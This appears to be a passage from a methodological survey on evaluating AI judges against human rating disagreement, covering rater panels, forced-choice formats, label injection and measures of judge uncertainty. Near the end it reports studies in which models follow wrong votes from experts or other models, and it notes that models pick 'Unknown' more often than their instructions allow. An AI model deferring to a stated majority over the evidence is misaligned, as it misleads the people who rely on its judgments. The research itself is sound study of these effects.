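The two panels are much closer in MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. For each comparison, two crowd workers and two experts chose the better answer or called a tie. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, where the two pools were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

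These percentages overstate the effect of changing the pool, because two pairs from the same pool would also differ. Jha reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. Suppose all the raters came from one pool, and on every comparison two-thirds of that pool preferred one answer, with the rest split evenly between the other answer and a tie. Two raters would then disagree half the time. When two pairs were each unanimous, they would give different labels 20% of the time and name opposite winners 10% of the time. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would lower both numbers somewhat, but most of the observed difference could come from having only two raters in each pool.

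Much of this averages out in a ranking. Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by the experts' labels and by the crowd's, and got the same order. MT-Bench's six models also kept their order. But Jha calculates that the MultiPref result was partly luck. Changing the pool shifted the models' win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart, which gave them a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, at least one would change position 86% of the time. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so sampling alone would shift a win rate by roughly one point. The observed shift is larger, so the two pools probably do differ a little.

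There is less evidence about rankings of judges. Jha tested three, and all of them agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. These figures cover only comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict when the two answers swapped places. In Jha's planned main analysis, which used all the comparisons, the difference was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval touched zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ranked first against both the crowd and the experts, but the order of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4 depended on which group they were compared with. The gaps between those two were a point or less and came from different subsets of comparisons, so chance could easily explain the change in order.

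### Changing the question

The form raters fill in can change their labels too. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of a task on offensive language and hate speech. The share of tweets labeled offensive or hateful varied between versions, with standard deviations of 2.7 to 3.3 percentage points. Each version had about 9,000 ratings, so random error would account for only about half a point, though differences between the people who answered each version could add more. Labels on individual tweets may have changed more than these averages suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

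SummEval contains a larger effect, even though the experts and summaries stayed the same across two rounds of rating. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second, when they could see each other's scores. A search for contested summaries would find many in the first round's ratings and far fewer in the second's.

Some changes of format matter less. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compared two ways of asking crowd workers how two passages of text are related. The two methods shared at least one label on about 88% of the items. Such overlap is easy to get, since both methods produced more than two labels per item on average, but it suggests that workers were responding to the passages as well as to the way they were asked.

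The format of the answer also affects AI judges' labels. When Jha changed only the form of a judge's output, from a small structured record to a single number, the judge gave the same label on 47% of 500 comparisons.

### What a forced choice hides

Most rating forms accept only one answer per item, which is called forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this hides essential information, because a rater may have to pick one answer after finding several reasonable. They call the answers a rater finds reasonable that rater's response set.

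Take a comment that raters must label "toxic" or "not toxic". Each rater has one of three response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. Let θ_T, θ_N and θ_B be the shares of raters with each set, and let f be the probability that someone who finds both answers reasonable picks "toxic". The observed label spread is then

share choosing "toxic" = θ_T + f × θ_B

share choosing "not toxic" = θ_N + (1 − f) × θ_B.

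Guerdan and colleagues write this as O = Fθ, where O is the label spread, θ holds the share of each response set, and F is a table of the probability of each choice given each set. Very different values of θ can produce the same O, as in these three cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 60% | 20% | 0% |
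| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of picking "toxic" if both are | any | 50% | 40% |
| **Observed: toxic–not toxic** | **40–60** | **40–60** | **40–60** |
| Raters who find "toxic" reasonable | 40% | 80% | 100% |

In the first case, raters fall into two camps, and each camp rejects the other's answer. In the third, everyone agrees that the comment can be read either way. A larger panel would measure the 40–60 split more precisely but wouldn't show which case produced it. Knowing f wouldn't be enough either, because if f is 50%, the share of raters who find both answers reasonable could still be anything from 0% to 80%.

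The difference can change decisions based on the labels. Suppose a platform removes a comment if at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable label. The platform should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the other two. A judge that outputs "not toxic" matches the majority in all three cases but leads to the wrong decision in two of them.

Forced choice can hide ambiguity completely. If all raters find both answers reasonable and all give the benefit of the doubt, f is zero, every label is "not toxic", and the raters appear to agree perfectly. A milder version of this may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues' raters, who could choose several labels, disagreed on items with five matching votes.

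Asking people to rate the item again reveals their doubts only if they don't always resolve them the same way. Someone who always picks "not toxic" when unsure will repeat that answer, just like someone who is certain of it.

### Letting raters mark every reasonable answer

Guerdan and colleagues prefer to fix this by giving the form one option for each possible response set. A yes-or-no task needs only an added "maybe" option, which raters are told to choose when both answers are reasonable. Researchers can then read θ directly from the spread of labels. This is impractical for longer scales, since a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets. Raters can instead mark every answer that could reasonably apply, though this may take more effort and cost more.

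Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, to find out how much the rating format matters when choosing a judge. In the worst case, the judge selected with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues asked each judge about each item ten times in both formats, which let them estimate how the judge turns a response set into a single answer. When a judge had to choose one answer and rejected a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" as reasonable ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges. They then selected the best judge by each of several agreement measures and tested it on two practical tasks, deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

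Forced-choice measures did worst when people and judges resolved their doubts differently. On the fluency task, picking the judge by one such measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The choice of measure didn't always matter. On SNLI, the same judge came first on both an ordinary agreement measure and the practical job. The best forced-choice measure was the KL divergence of the judge's spread from the human one. It did nearly as well as response sets until the chance that a person who rejected an output would also have accepted it reached 20% to 30%.

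The human labels for all 11 rating tasks came from forced choices, not response sets. The researchers therefore had to assume how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they repeated the analysis over the range of values they had measured in judges. The reversed toxicity ranking described earlier depends on such an assumption. Both practical jobs also define the right decision by response sets, which favors measures based on them. Forced choice is the right target for a user who only wants to predict which single label people will pick.

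The experiments still show that judges handle doubt differently, because the researchers measured this directly. The results also suggest a small check for existing datasets. Collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items was enough to estimate F and choose judges almost as well as with full response sets.

### Panel and format in a borrowed spread

Injection copies a donor item's spread without recording who produced it or how. Suppose 90% of experts and 40% of crowd workers would answer "yes" to a donor item. A panel with two experts for every three crowd workers will split 60–40. Experts alone would split 90–10, and the experimenter might not count the item as contested. Crowd workers alone would split 40–60, and the experimenter would match the donor with clear "no" items instead of clear "yes" items. If the experimenter injects the mixed panel's 60–40 spread into an item that only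 experts have rated, the disagreement in the data will partly reflect who was recruited for the donor panel.

The borrowed disagreement also reflects the donor's question format. ChaosNLI's raters each chose one label, so the 50–50 split on the parachute sentence could mean that half of them were sure of one answer and half of the other, or that all hundred found both answers reasonable and picked one. After the injection, nobody can tell which kind of disagreement the clear item has received.

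This makes it hard to say what a good judge should do with the treated items. An experimenter might give a 40–60 spread to a set of harmless comments. Under the removal rule above, a platform should keep them all if the spread represents two camps, and remove them all if it represents general doubt. The injected labels are the same in both cases, so an experimenter who scores filtering decisions has to assume one or the other.

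The consensus items may be flawed too. Raters who must pick one answer can all pick the same one even when they share doubts about it. Injection is supposed to add disagreement to clear items, but some of these may have been ambiguous from the start. An experimenter can screen for this by asking a new group to mark every reasonable answer and keeping only the items on which nearly everyone marks the same answer and only that answer.

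### How far matching helps

A defender of injection can reply that these problems come from careless choice of donors. The experimenter could take the donor and consensus items from the same raters, with the same instructions and the same form. The experimenter would then never assign an expert panel's disagreement to an item that crowd workers had rated, or mix spreads from a task with a "maybe" option with spreads from one without it.

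The reply is persuasive, particularly about instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts using vague coding rules and reached an alpha of about 0.27. After they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, their alpha on the same texts was 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from having written the new rules themselves, but its size suggests that much of the original disagreement was due to the instructions. A donor spread from the first round would have included disagreement caused by the vague rules and passed it on to any item that received the spread.

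Nakamura and colleagues also found that different kinds of raters struggle with some of the same texts. They gave texts from 14 political science studies to 165 crowd workers. Two crowd workers were about ten percentage points more likely to disagree on texts that had split the three researchers than on texts where the researchers had been unanimous. The crowd workers agreed much less with the researchers overall, so the two panels' spreads weren't interchangeable. But whether a text is contested seems to depend partly on the text itself, so a donor chosen with one panel has a fair chance of being contested by another.

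Even perfectly matched panels can label differently, because people with similar backgrounds don't respond to content in the same way. *Who and What?* (2026) studied how wording and raters' characteristics affect labels. It compared two statistical models of ratings that similar mixes of people gave the same texts under the same guidelines, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. Matching panels by age, gender or occupation will therefore miss much of what drives their labels. Using the same people avoids this problem, but a person who dissents on a joke about religion has no particular reason to dissent on a plain insult.

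People can also resolve doubt differently from item to item, even on the same form. A rater who finds both answers reasonable might give a joke the benefit of the doubt but not a possible slur. In the notation above, f differs between the two comments, so identical spreads can reflect different amounts of doubt. The general model of Guerdan and colleagues allows a separate F for each item, though their experiments assumed one fixed rate per task. An experimenter who collects response sets for the donor items learns how much doubt those items caused, but still has no evidence that the consensus item caused any.

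The AI judge's form also needs to match the one the human raters used, though the same form may not affect the judge the way it affects people. Reiter and colleagues tested seven language models on the 3,000 tweets, using 12 versions of the task. Showing six tweets at once instead of one raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for the other four, so no single format adjustment could bring all seven closer to the human raters.

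Finally, a matched panel can still be unsuitable. If an experimenter took both donor and consensus items from SummEval's crowd ratings, the panel, instructions and form would all match. The panel would also be reliable, but its ratings would contain no detectable information about which system wrote the better summaries.

An experimenter can learn more by deliberately varying the panel and the format. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends having the same people rate many of the same items, collecting repeated judgments, and recording who the raters are. With such data, an experimenter can repeat the injection with the same donor items, changing either the panel or the form that the labels come from. If the ranking of judges changes between runs, it depends on the source of the disagreement as well as on its amount.

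Few datasets allow this. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges and found only SummEval suitable for a full item-by-item comparison of two panels. Some of the others would also be poor sources of donors. For example, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three closest ratings out of up to five, so their label spreads understate how much people disagreed. DICES-350 failed Narayanan's test only because all its responses come from one chatbot. That rules out comparing systems but doesn't prevent injection. All its raters labeled the same conversations, so an experimenter could draw donor spreads from different groups of raters and see how much the results change.

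## Judges on items that divide people

An injection test measures something about a judge only if its results predict how that judge behaves on real items that people disagree on. Studies of that behavior seem to contradict each other. Some find that AI models are less certain about the same texts that divide people, while others find that judges' outputs barely reflect human disagreement. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured uncertainty differently.

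### Four measures of a judge's uncertainty

| Measure | How an experimenter gets it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities over labels | Read them from the judge's next-word scores, or ask the judge to state percentages | Overconfidence, general caution |
| Variation across runs | Give the judge the same item many times | How much randomness the settings allow |
| Disagreement among judges | Give the item to several models | Weak models, mistakes that the models share |
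| An explicit "unsure" answer | Add an option such as "tie" or "hard to say" | The instructions for using the option |

The four measures can conflict even for a perfect judge. Suppose a judge correctly predicts that six in ten people would call comment A toxic. If the instructions ask for the label most people would choose, it should answer "toxic" with a probability near 1 in every run, and other perfect judges would do the same. The 60–40 split would show up only if the experimenter asked for percentages or offered an "unsure" option.

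Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, make a similar point about confidence. If raters split 60–40 on an item and the majority label counts as correct, a model that is 100% confident in that label is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is a poor forecast of people's answers, since 40% of the raters disagreed.

### Probabilities over labels

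In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether AI judges' probabilities are more spread out on items that divide people. They used 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, and for each one at least two people had judged which of two chatbot answers was better. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation between the spread of its probabilities and the spread of the human verdicts was 0.19 to 0.27, depending on the prompt. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model scored the answers and about zero when it only had to name the better one.

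They also tested both models on 1,000 chatbot responses from HelpSteer2, which several people had rated on five qualities.

| Correlation with human spread | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The zeros are unexplained. Wang and colleagues suspected that the judges, which rated all five qualities in one go, had become more certain by the end of the list. But the judges' probabilities were about as spread out for the last two qualities as for the first three.

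The other correlations may look weaker than they are, because small panels give a poor estimate of how divided people are. The MT-Bench comparisons have about 2.6 human verdicts each, and HelpSteer2 keeps only the three closest ratings. With only three labels per ChaosNLI item, even a perfect judge's entropy correlation would reach only about 0.44. If the limit is similar here, GPT-4o reached roughly half or more of the highest possible correlation on most of these tests.

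The result also depends on whether a measure captures how uncertain a judge is overall or which items it is most uncertain about. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before scoring MT-Bench answers, it appeared much more certain, but its uncertainty tracked human disagreement almost as well as before. The average standard deviation of its probabilities fell from 0.116 to 0.041, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the rank correlation between standard deviation and human disagreement fell only from 0.24 to 0.21.

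### Reasoning models and the most contested items

Ni and colleagues asked models what percentage of people would apply a label, such as "hateful", to a text. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which the developer had trained on problems with checkable answers. They used two measures:

- **Variance correlation** shows whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items that divided people more.
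- **Distance** is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages.

The model with the smallest average error may not be the one that best ranks items by how contested they are. Suppose 33% of people call one post hateful and 40% call another hateful, so the second is more contested. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is off by 7 points on each but gets the order wrong. A model that predicts 15% and 40% is off by 9 points on average but gets the order right.

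When the prompt contained no worked examples, the average variance correlation on random samples of 1,000 items ranged from 0.10 for ambiguous emotions to 0.37 for hate speech. The reasoning models didn't differ significantly from the ordinary ones on this measure but did slightly better on distance.

The ordinary models did better than the reasoning models on a second set of items, chosen so that at least a third of the raters were in the minority. The reasoning models had the smaller distance in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of training harms a model's ability to predict disagreement. The table gives the average distances for prompts without worked examples and includes a simple baseline.

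| Average distance on the most contested items | Helpfulness | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, direct answer | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Ordinary models, reasoning first | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning models | 0.240 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| Answering "50%" every time | at most 0.167 | at most 0.167 | at most 0.167 | at most 0.167 | at most 0.167 |

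The researchers chose items whose true percentages all lie between 33% and 67%, so the baseline, a constant answer of 50%, is never off by more than 17 points. It beats every average in the table without using the text. On these items, a model scores well on distance mainly by giving middling percentages, and the reasoning models may simply have given them less often. In four of the five columns, the reasoning models also beat ordinary models that answered directly, which suggests that the training wasn't the only factor.

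Some evidence suggests that reasoning models and ordinary models approach the task differently. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while V3's took account of people from different backgrounds.

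### Variation across runs

Running a judge several times is an easy way to measure its uncertainty, but how well this works depends on the model. Nakamura and colleagues had three researchers label texts from 14 political science studies. They also had seven open models label each text ten times, with settings that allowed some randomness, and counted how often a model's label changed at least once.

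| Share of texts whose label changed | Researchers agreed | Researchers split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Even GPT-OSS-20B gave the same label in all ten runs on 59% of the texts that the researchers disagreed about, so a repeated label is poor evidence that a text is clear. Ten runs are also too few to detect slight uncertainty, because a model that gives its preferred label a probability of 0.99 will repeat it in all ten runs 90% of the time.

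Nakamura and colleagues also reworded the instructions, making 64 versions of each prompt by adding or removing parts such as the definition or the classification rules. Six of the seven models changed their labels more on texts the researchers had disagreed about than on texts they had agreed about. One of the six was Qwen2.5-7B, which had shown no such difference in repeated runs.

Asking a judge to state a percentage also works better than running it repeatedly. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 settings, and stated percentages had the higher variance correlation in 95% of them. One likely reason is that the prompt for repeated runs asked for the most likely human label. A judge that follows this instruction well should give the same answer every time, however divided people are.

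### Disagreement among judges

The best evidence that AI models register human disagreement comes from comparing models with each other. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label the texts from the 14 studies, choosing between two answers. For each text, they calculated 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". The result is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

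In the seven studies on which the researchers agreed most, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

The selection effect doesn't explain this pattern. In a separate check, Nakamura and colleagues sorted the texts by whether two of the researchers agreed, then compared the models' labels with the third researcher's. Agreement with the third researcher fell from about 89% on texts where the other two agreed to 66% where they disagreed in the first group of studies, and from 81% to 65% in the second. If all the texts had been equally hard and everyone's errors independent, sorting by two people's labels wouldn't have affected agreement with the third.

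Disagreement among models also predicted disagreement among new people. Crowd workers labeled the ten texts in each study that had divided the models most and the ten that had divided them least. Their disagreement was 0.14 higher on the texts that had divided the models most, on the same 0-to-0.5 scale. This compares only the two extremes, so it is weak evidence about the many texts in between.

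### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is much less favorable to panels of judges. The study gave 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of the hundred human labels.

If the judges' errors were independent, a panel of nine would be far more reliable than one judge. Kohli measured how far the errors coincided and converted the result into a number of effective votes:

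effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391 on the MNLI items, the formula gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes of nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
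| Effective votes of ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Panel's vote matches human majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge matches human majority | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but matched the human majority on only 90.9% of those. If their errors were independent, a unanimous panel would almost never be wrong. On the remaining items, the panel's vote matched the human majority 63.1% of the time.

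Some of these errors are only disagreements with a narrow majority. If people split 52–48 and all nine judges choose the smaller side, the study counts nine errors, although nearly half of the human raters would agree with the judges. Human labels also share errors on divided items, because many people choose the smaller side. This is why the human labels count as fewer than ten votes, even though Kohli drew them independently from each item's spread.

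Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. They also shared a bias toward "contradiction". It was the correct answer on 16.5% of the items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that every judge got wrong. The prompt may have contributed to this bias by using the technical terms "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" instead of the plainer wording common in crowdsourcing.

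Judges from different companies still made correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different families, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the judges to reason first made the problem slightly worse, reducing the effective votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

Disagreement among judges is a poor gauge of ambiguity when they share errors, because a panel can be unanimous on an item that divides people. If nine judges answered like nine people drawn independently from a population split 60–40, they would all agree only 1% of the time. Two such people would agree 52% of the time. A panel with about two effective votes will therefore often be unanimous on a contested item.

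Making the judges better wouldn't necessarily help. If they all always identified the majority answer, they would never disagree, so the panel couldn't be used to detect ambiguity. Disagreement can also come from one weak model. Nakamura and colleagues recommend excluding models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

On the MNLI items, the rank correlation between the panel's entropy and the human entropy was 0.30. This is compatible with the threefold difference that Nakamura and colleagues found, because group averages can differ greatly even when the correlation across individual items is weak. For example, if 30% of texts divide people, and a panel disagrees on 60% of those and 25% of the rest, the correlation is only about 0.34. The panel would agree on 40% of the texts that divide people, and about half of the texts it disagreed on would be clear to people.

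A panel of judges can still help estimate how many texts are ambiguous if people check a random sample. Nakamura and colleagues propose using that sample to correct the panel's count. Suppose the judges disagree on 200 of 1,000 texts. People review 100 random texts and find 30 ambiguous, but the judges disagreed on only 20 of those 100. Each reviewed text stands for ten, so the estimate rises by 10 × (30 − 20), from 200 to 300. The correction doesn't identify which texts the judges missed.

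### An explicit "unsure" answer

The simplest way to find out whether a judge is unsure is to include that as an answer option. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, 2026) asked ten recent models 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. One question was whether the opinion followed the text of the law or its purpose. The models could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Three people with legal training answered the same questions.

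All ten models chose "Unknown" more often when the three people split 2–1 than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are uncertain about the same items as people.

The grouping of the questions weakens this conclusion. With only three permitted answers, three people can all give different answers only if one chose "Unknown". Some of the 2–1 splits must also include "Unknown" votes. The models may therefore be agreeing with people that an opinion contains too little evidence, rather than recognizing that it supports two readings. A better test would exclude questions on which anyone chose "Unknown" and compare unanimous answers with 2–1 splits between the two sides.

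For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch with a human annotator was that the model chose "Unknown" and the person picked a side. The models did this even though the prompt told them to choose "Unknown" only if the evidence was absent, balanced or contradictory.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that judges take sides where people have no consensus. They collected questions from ten datasets, on topics such as moral dilemmas, political controversies and personal taste. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered them in different roles:

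- As answer generators, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As pairwise judges, they read two short essays defending opposite answers and chose the better one or called a tie.
- As pointwise judges, they scored each essay separately, and equal scores counted as neutral.

The models were usually most neutral as answer generators. As pairwise judges, every model took sides more often on every dataset. As pointwise judges, the models took sides more often on controversial questions but were more neutral when choosing between two explanations of an event.

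A judge can be uncertain about a question and still prefer one of two essays on it, because the prompts told the judges to consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. Radharapu and colleagues report that the judges put reasoning and presentation ahead of the position an essay took. A judge can also score two answers equally without being uncertain about the question. When the researchers replaced the essays with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave both very low scores, which counted as extreme neutrality.

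The benchmark also includes only questions that its creators consider contested. A judge that called every comparison a tie would get a perfect neutrality score, so the test can't distinguish a judge that recognizes disagreement from one that never picks a side. For three of the topics, Radharapu and colleagues compared the judges' answers with the spread of real people's answers and found that the more decisive judges were further from it. This comparison has the same weakness, because the researchers had picked items on which people were closely divided.

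The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zheng and colleagues measured whether models use an "unsure" label more on some questions than on others, while Radharapu and colleagues measured how often models choose between two essays when every question is contested. The same model could use "unsure" more on some questions and still often choose an essay when all the questions are contested.

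### Training judges to match label spreads

Developers usually train a judge on majority labels, which teaches it to be confident on every item. Chen and colleagues trained judges on the spread of human labels instead. Their training minimizes

α × KL(p′ ‖ q) + (1 − α) × (−log qₘ)

where q is the judge's set of probabilities, qₘ is its probability for the majority label, and α sets the balance between the two goals. The first term rewards matching the human spread. The second rewards confidence in the majority label, which keeps the training stable.

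The spread p′ is an altered version of the observed one, p. Many items have only a few labels, so p is a rough estimate of the spread a larger panel would give. At each step, the program searches for the p′ near p that the current judge matches worst, and trains the judge on it. A judge that does well on the worst nearby spread should also do well on the larger panel's spread, if that spread is close to p. At the widest setting Chen and colleagues tried, a label's share on a yes-or-no item can move by up to 18 percentage points.

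The resulting judges came closer to the spread of human ratings than judges trained on majority labels. But lowering a judge's confidence on every item can produce much of such a gain, as the label-smoothing experiment on ChaosNLI showed.

Training on worst-case spreads can encourage caution even on clear items. Suppose every rater says "yes" and the search can lower that share to as little as 82%. A judge that is nearly certain of "yes" would match the altered spread very badly. If we ignore the second term of the formula, the safest probability for "yes" is about 0.93, where the judge does equally well on the original and altered spreads. The search takes five small steps from the original spread, so it may not find the worst case. It alters the spread based on the human labels and the judge's current output, regardless of whether the wording is unclear.

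Training a model on the spread of human ratings can teach it which items divide people. Ni and colleagues trained a small model, DeBERTa-V3, to predict the share of people who would apply a label. On hate speech, the correlation between its predicted variance and the human variance was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model that stated percentages directly. On HelpSteer2 the correlation was only 0.02, so the method doesn't work for every task.

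Chen and colleagues' judges may have learned the same thing, but the two main metrics can't show whether they did. KL divergence doesn't separate general caution from recognition of contested items, and accuracy depends only on the most likely label. An entropy correlation, or separate results for clear and contested items, would be more informative.

### Testing injection against real contested items

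The natural way to validate an injection test is to check whether judges that score well on injected items also recognize real disagreement. No published study appears to have run the full injection procedure, so it seems no one has made this comparison either.

One reason to expect a poor match from label-only injection is that the test uses a judge's outputs only on clear items, not on contested ones. The table gives the total variation distance for three judges on items where "yes" is the majority answer.

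| Judge's probability of "yes" | Clear items, real labels | Clear items, injected 60–40 | Contested items, real 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every item | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 60% on every item | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% on clear items, 60% on contested ones | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |

Only the third judge can tell clear items from contested ones. Injection gives it the same score as the judge that is always confident, and ranks both below the judge that always hedges. Testing on the contested items alone doesn't distinguish the third judge either, because it ties with the judge that always hedges. An experimenter has to test the judges on both kinds of item, with their real labels.

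A validation study could use the αNLI part of ChaosNLI, which has many clear items and many divided ones. The experimenter would give each judge an injection score on the clear items, then calculate the judge's entropy correlation on a separate set of items with their original labels. If the injection score works, judges with better scores should have higher entropy correlations. The score should also predict those correlations better than a judge's average confidence on clear items does. If it doesn't, the experimenter could skip the injection and measure confidence instead.

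Such a study would need many judges, since each one supplies a single data point. With ten judges, a correlation of 0.6 between the two scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Even that interval assumes the judges are independent, but Kohli's results suggest that models from different companies often aren't.

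## Changing the item or what the judge is shown

Unlike label-only injection, the other two versions of the test change the judge's input, either by showing it how people voted or by editing the item. The judge's output can then change too, but the change may have little to do with ambiguity.

### Showing the judge human labels

Putting human annotations in the prompt can make AI judges agree more with each other. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 annotations of responses that AI agents had written on a user's behalf, such as messages and posts. For each task, people read two responses, marked whether each one leaked private information or omitted something the task needed, and explained their answers. Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked new responses to the same tasks. Adding the annotations of the two original responses to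 the prompt raised the average kappa between judges from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions.

Those annotations were about other responses, whereas an injection test would give the judge votes on the item it is judging. Tamber and colleagues did this only in a smaller experiment, in which they labeled 60 responses themselves and compared the judges' labels with their own.

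| Kappa with the researchers' labels | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, no annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Judges, annotations of the other response | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Judges, annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Majority of the human annotators | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Copying the annotators' majority can't fully explain the gains, because all four judges beat that majority on omissions. The written explanations may have helped by pointing to details a judge had missed. But GPT-5.5's kappa for leaks rose from 0.59 to 0.67 when it saw annotations of the other response, then fell back to 0.59 when it also saw votes on the response it was judging. With 60 responses, the drop could be chance, but it would also happen if a good judge gave up some correct answers to agree with the majority.

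A borrowed label spread has no explanations that fit the new item, so the judge gets only the votes.

### Deference to a majority

Models often follow votes even when the votes are wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and added that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers picked that answer at random, so it was right about half the time. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong language models 16.0% of the time. With no votes, the models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong. On moral questions, they followed the wrong experts 63.9% of the time.

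The questions and the number of votes were the same in both cases, so ambiguity in the questions can't explain why experts had more influence. Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the change in probabilities for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Nine wrong experts shifted its answers by an average of 7.97 in log-odds, enough to lower a 95% probability of "yes" to below 1%. Nine wrong friends shifted them by an average of 2.31, enough to lower it to about 65%.

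Bajaj and Tiganj used only unanimous groups, and a 6–4 vote may have less influence. Still, a judge that drops from 95% to 60% after seeing a 6–4 vote may be reacting to the vote and not to anything unclear in the item. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes informational influence, in which a model treats other opinions as evidence, from normative influence, in which it goes along with the group. Either could cause the drop. If the judge is instructed to predict how people will vote, 60% is a sensible answer because the prompt includes the result.

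A control can expose this by showing the judge the same votes on clear and contested items. The table gives the probability of "yes" from three hypothetical judges, before and after adding to the prompt that six of ten people said "yes".

| Judge | Clear item, no votes | Clear item, 6–4 | Contested item, no votes | Contested item, 6–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the shares it sees | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
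| Follows the majority it sees | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Relies mainly on the text | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An experimenter who used only clear items would conclude that the first judge detects ambiguity. Testing both clear and contested items shows that only the third judge still distinguishes them after seeing the votes.

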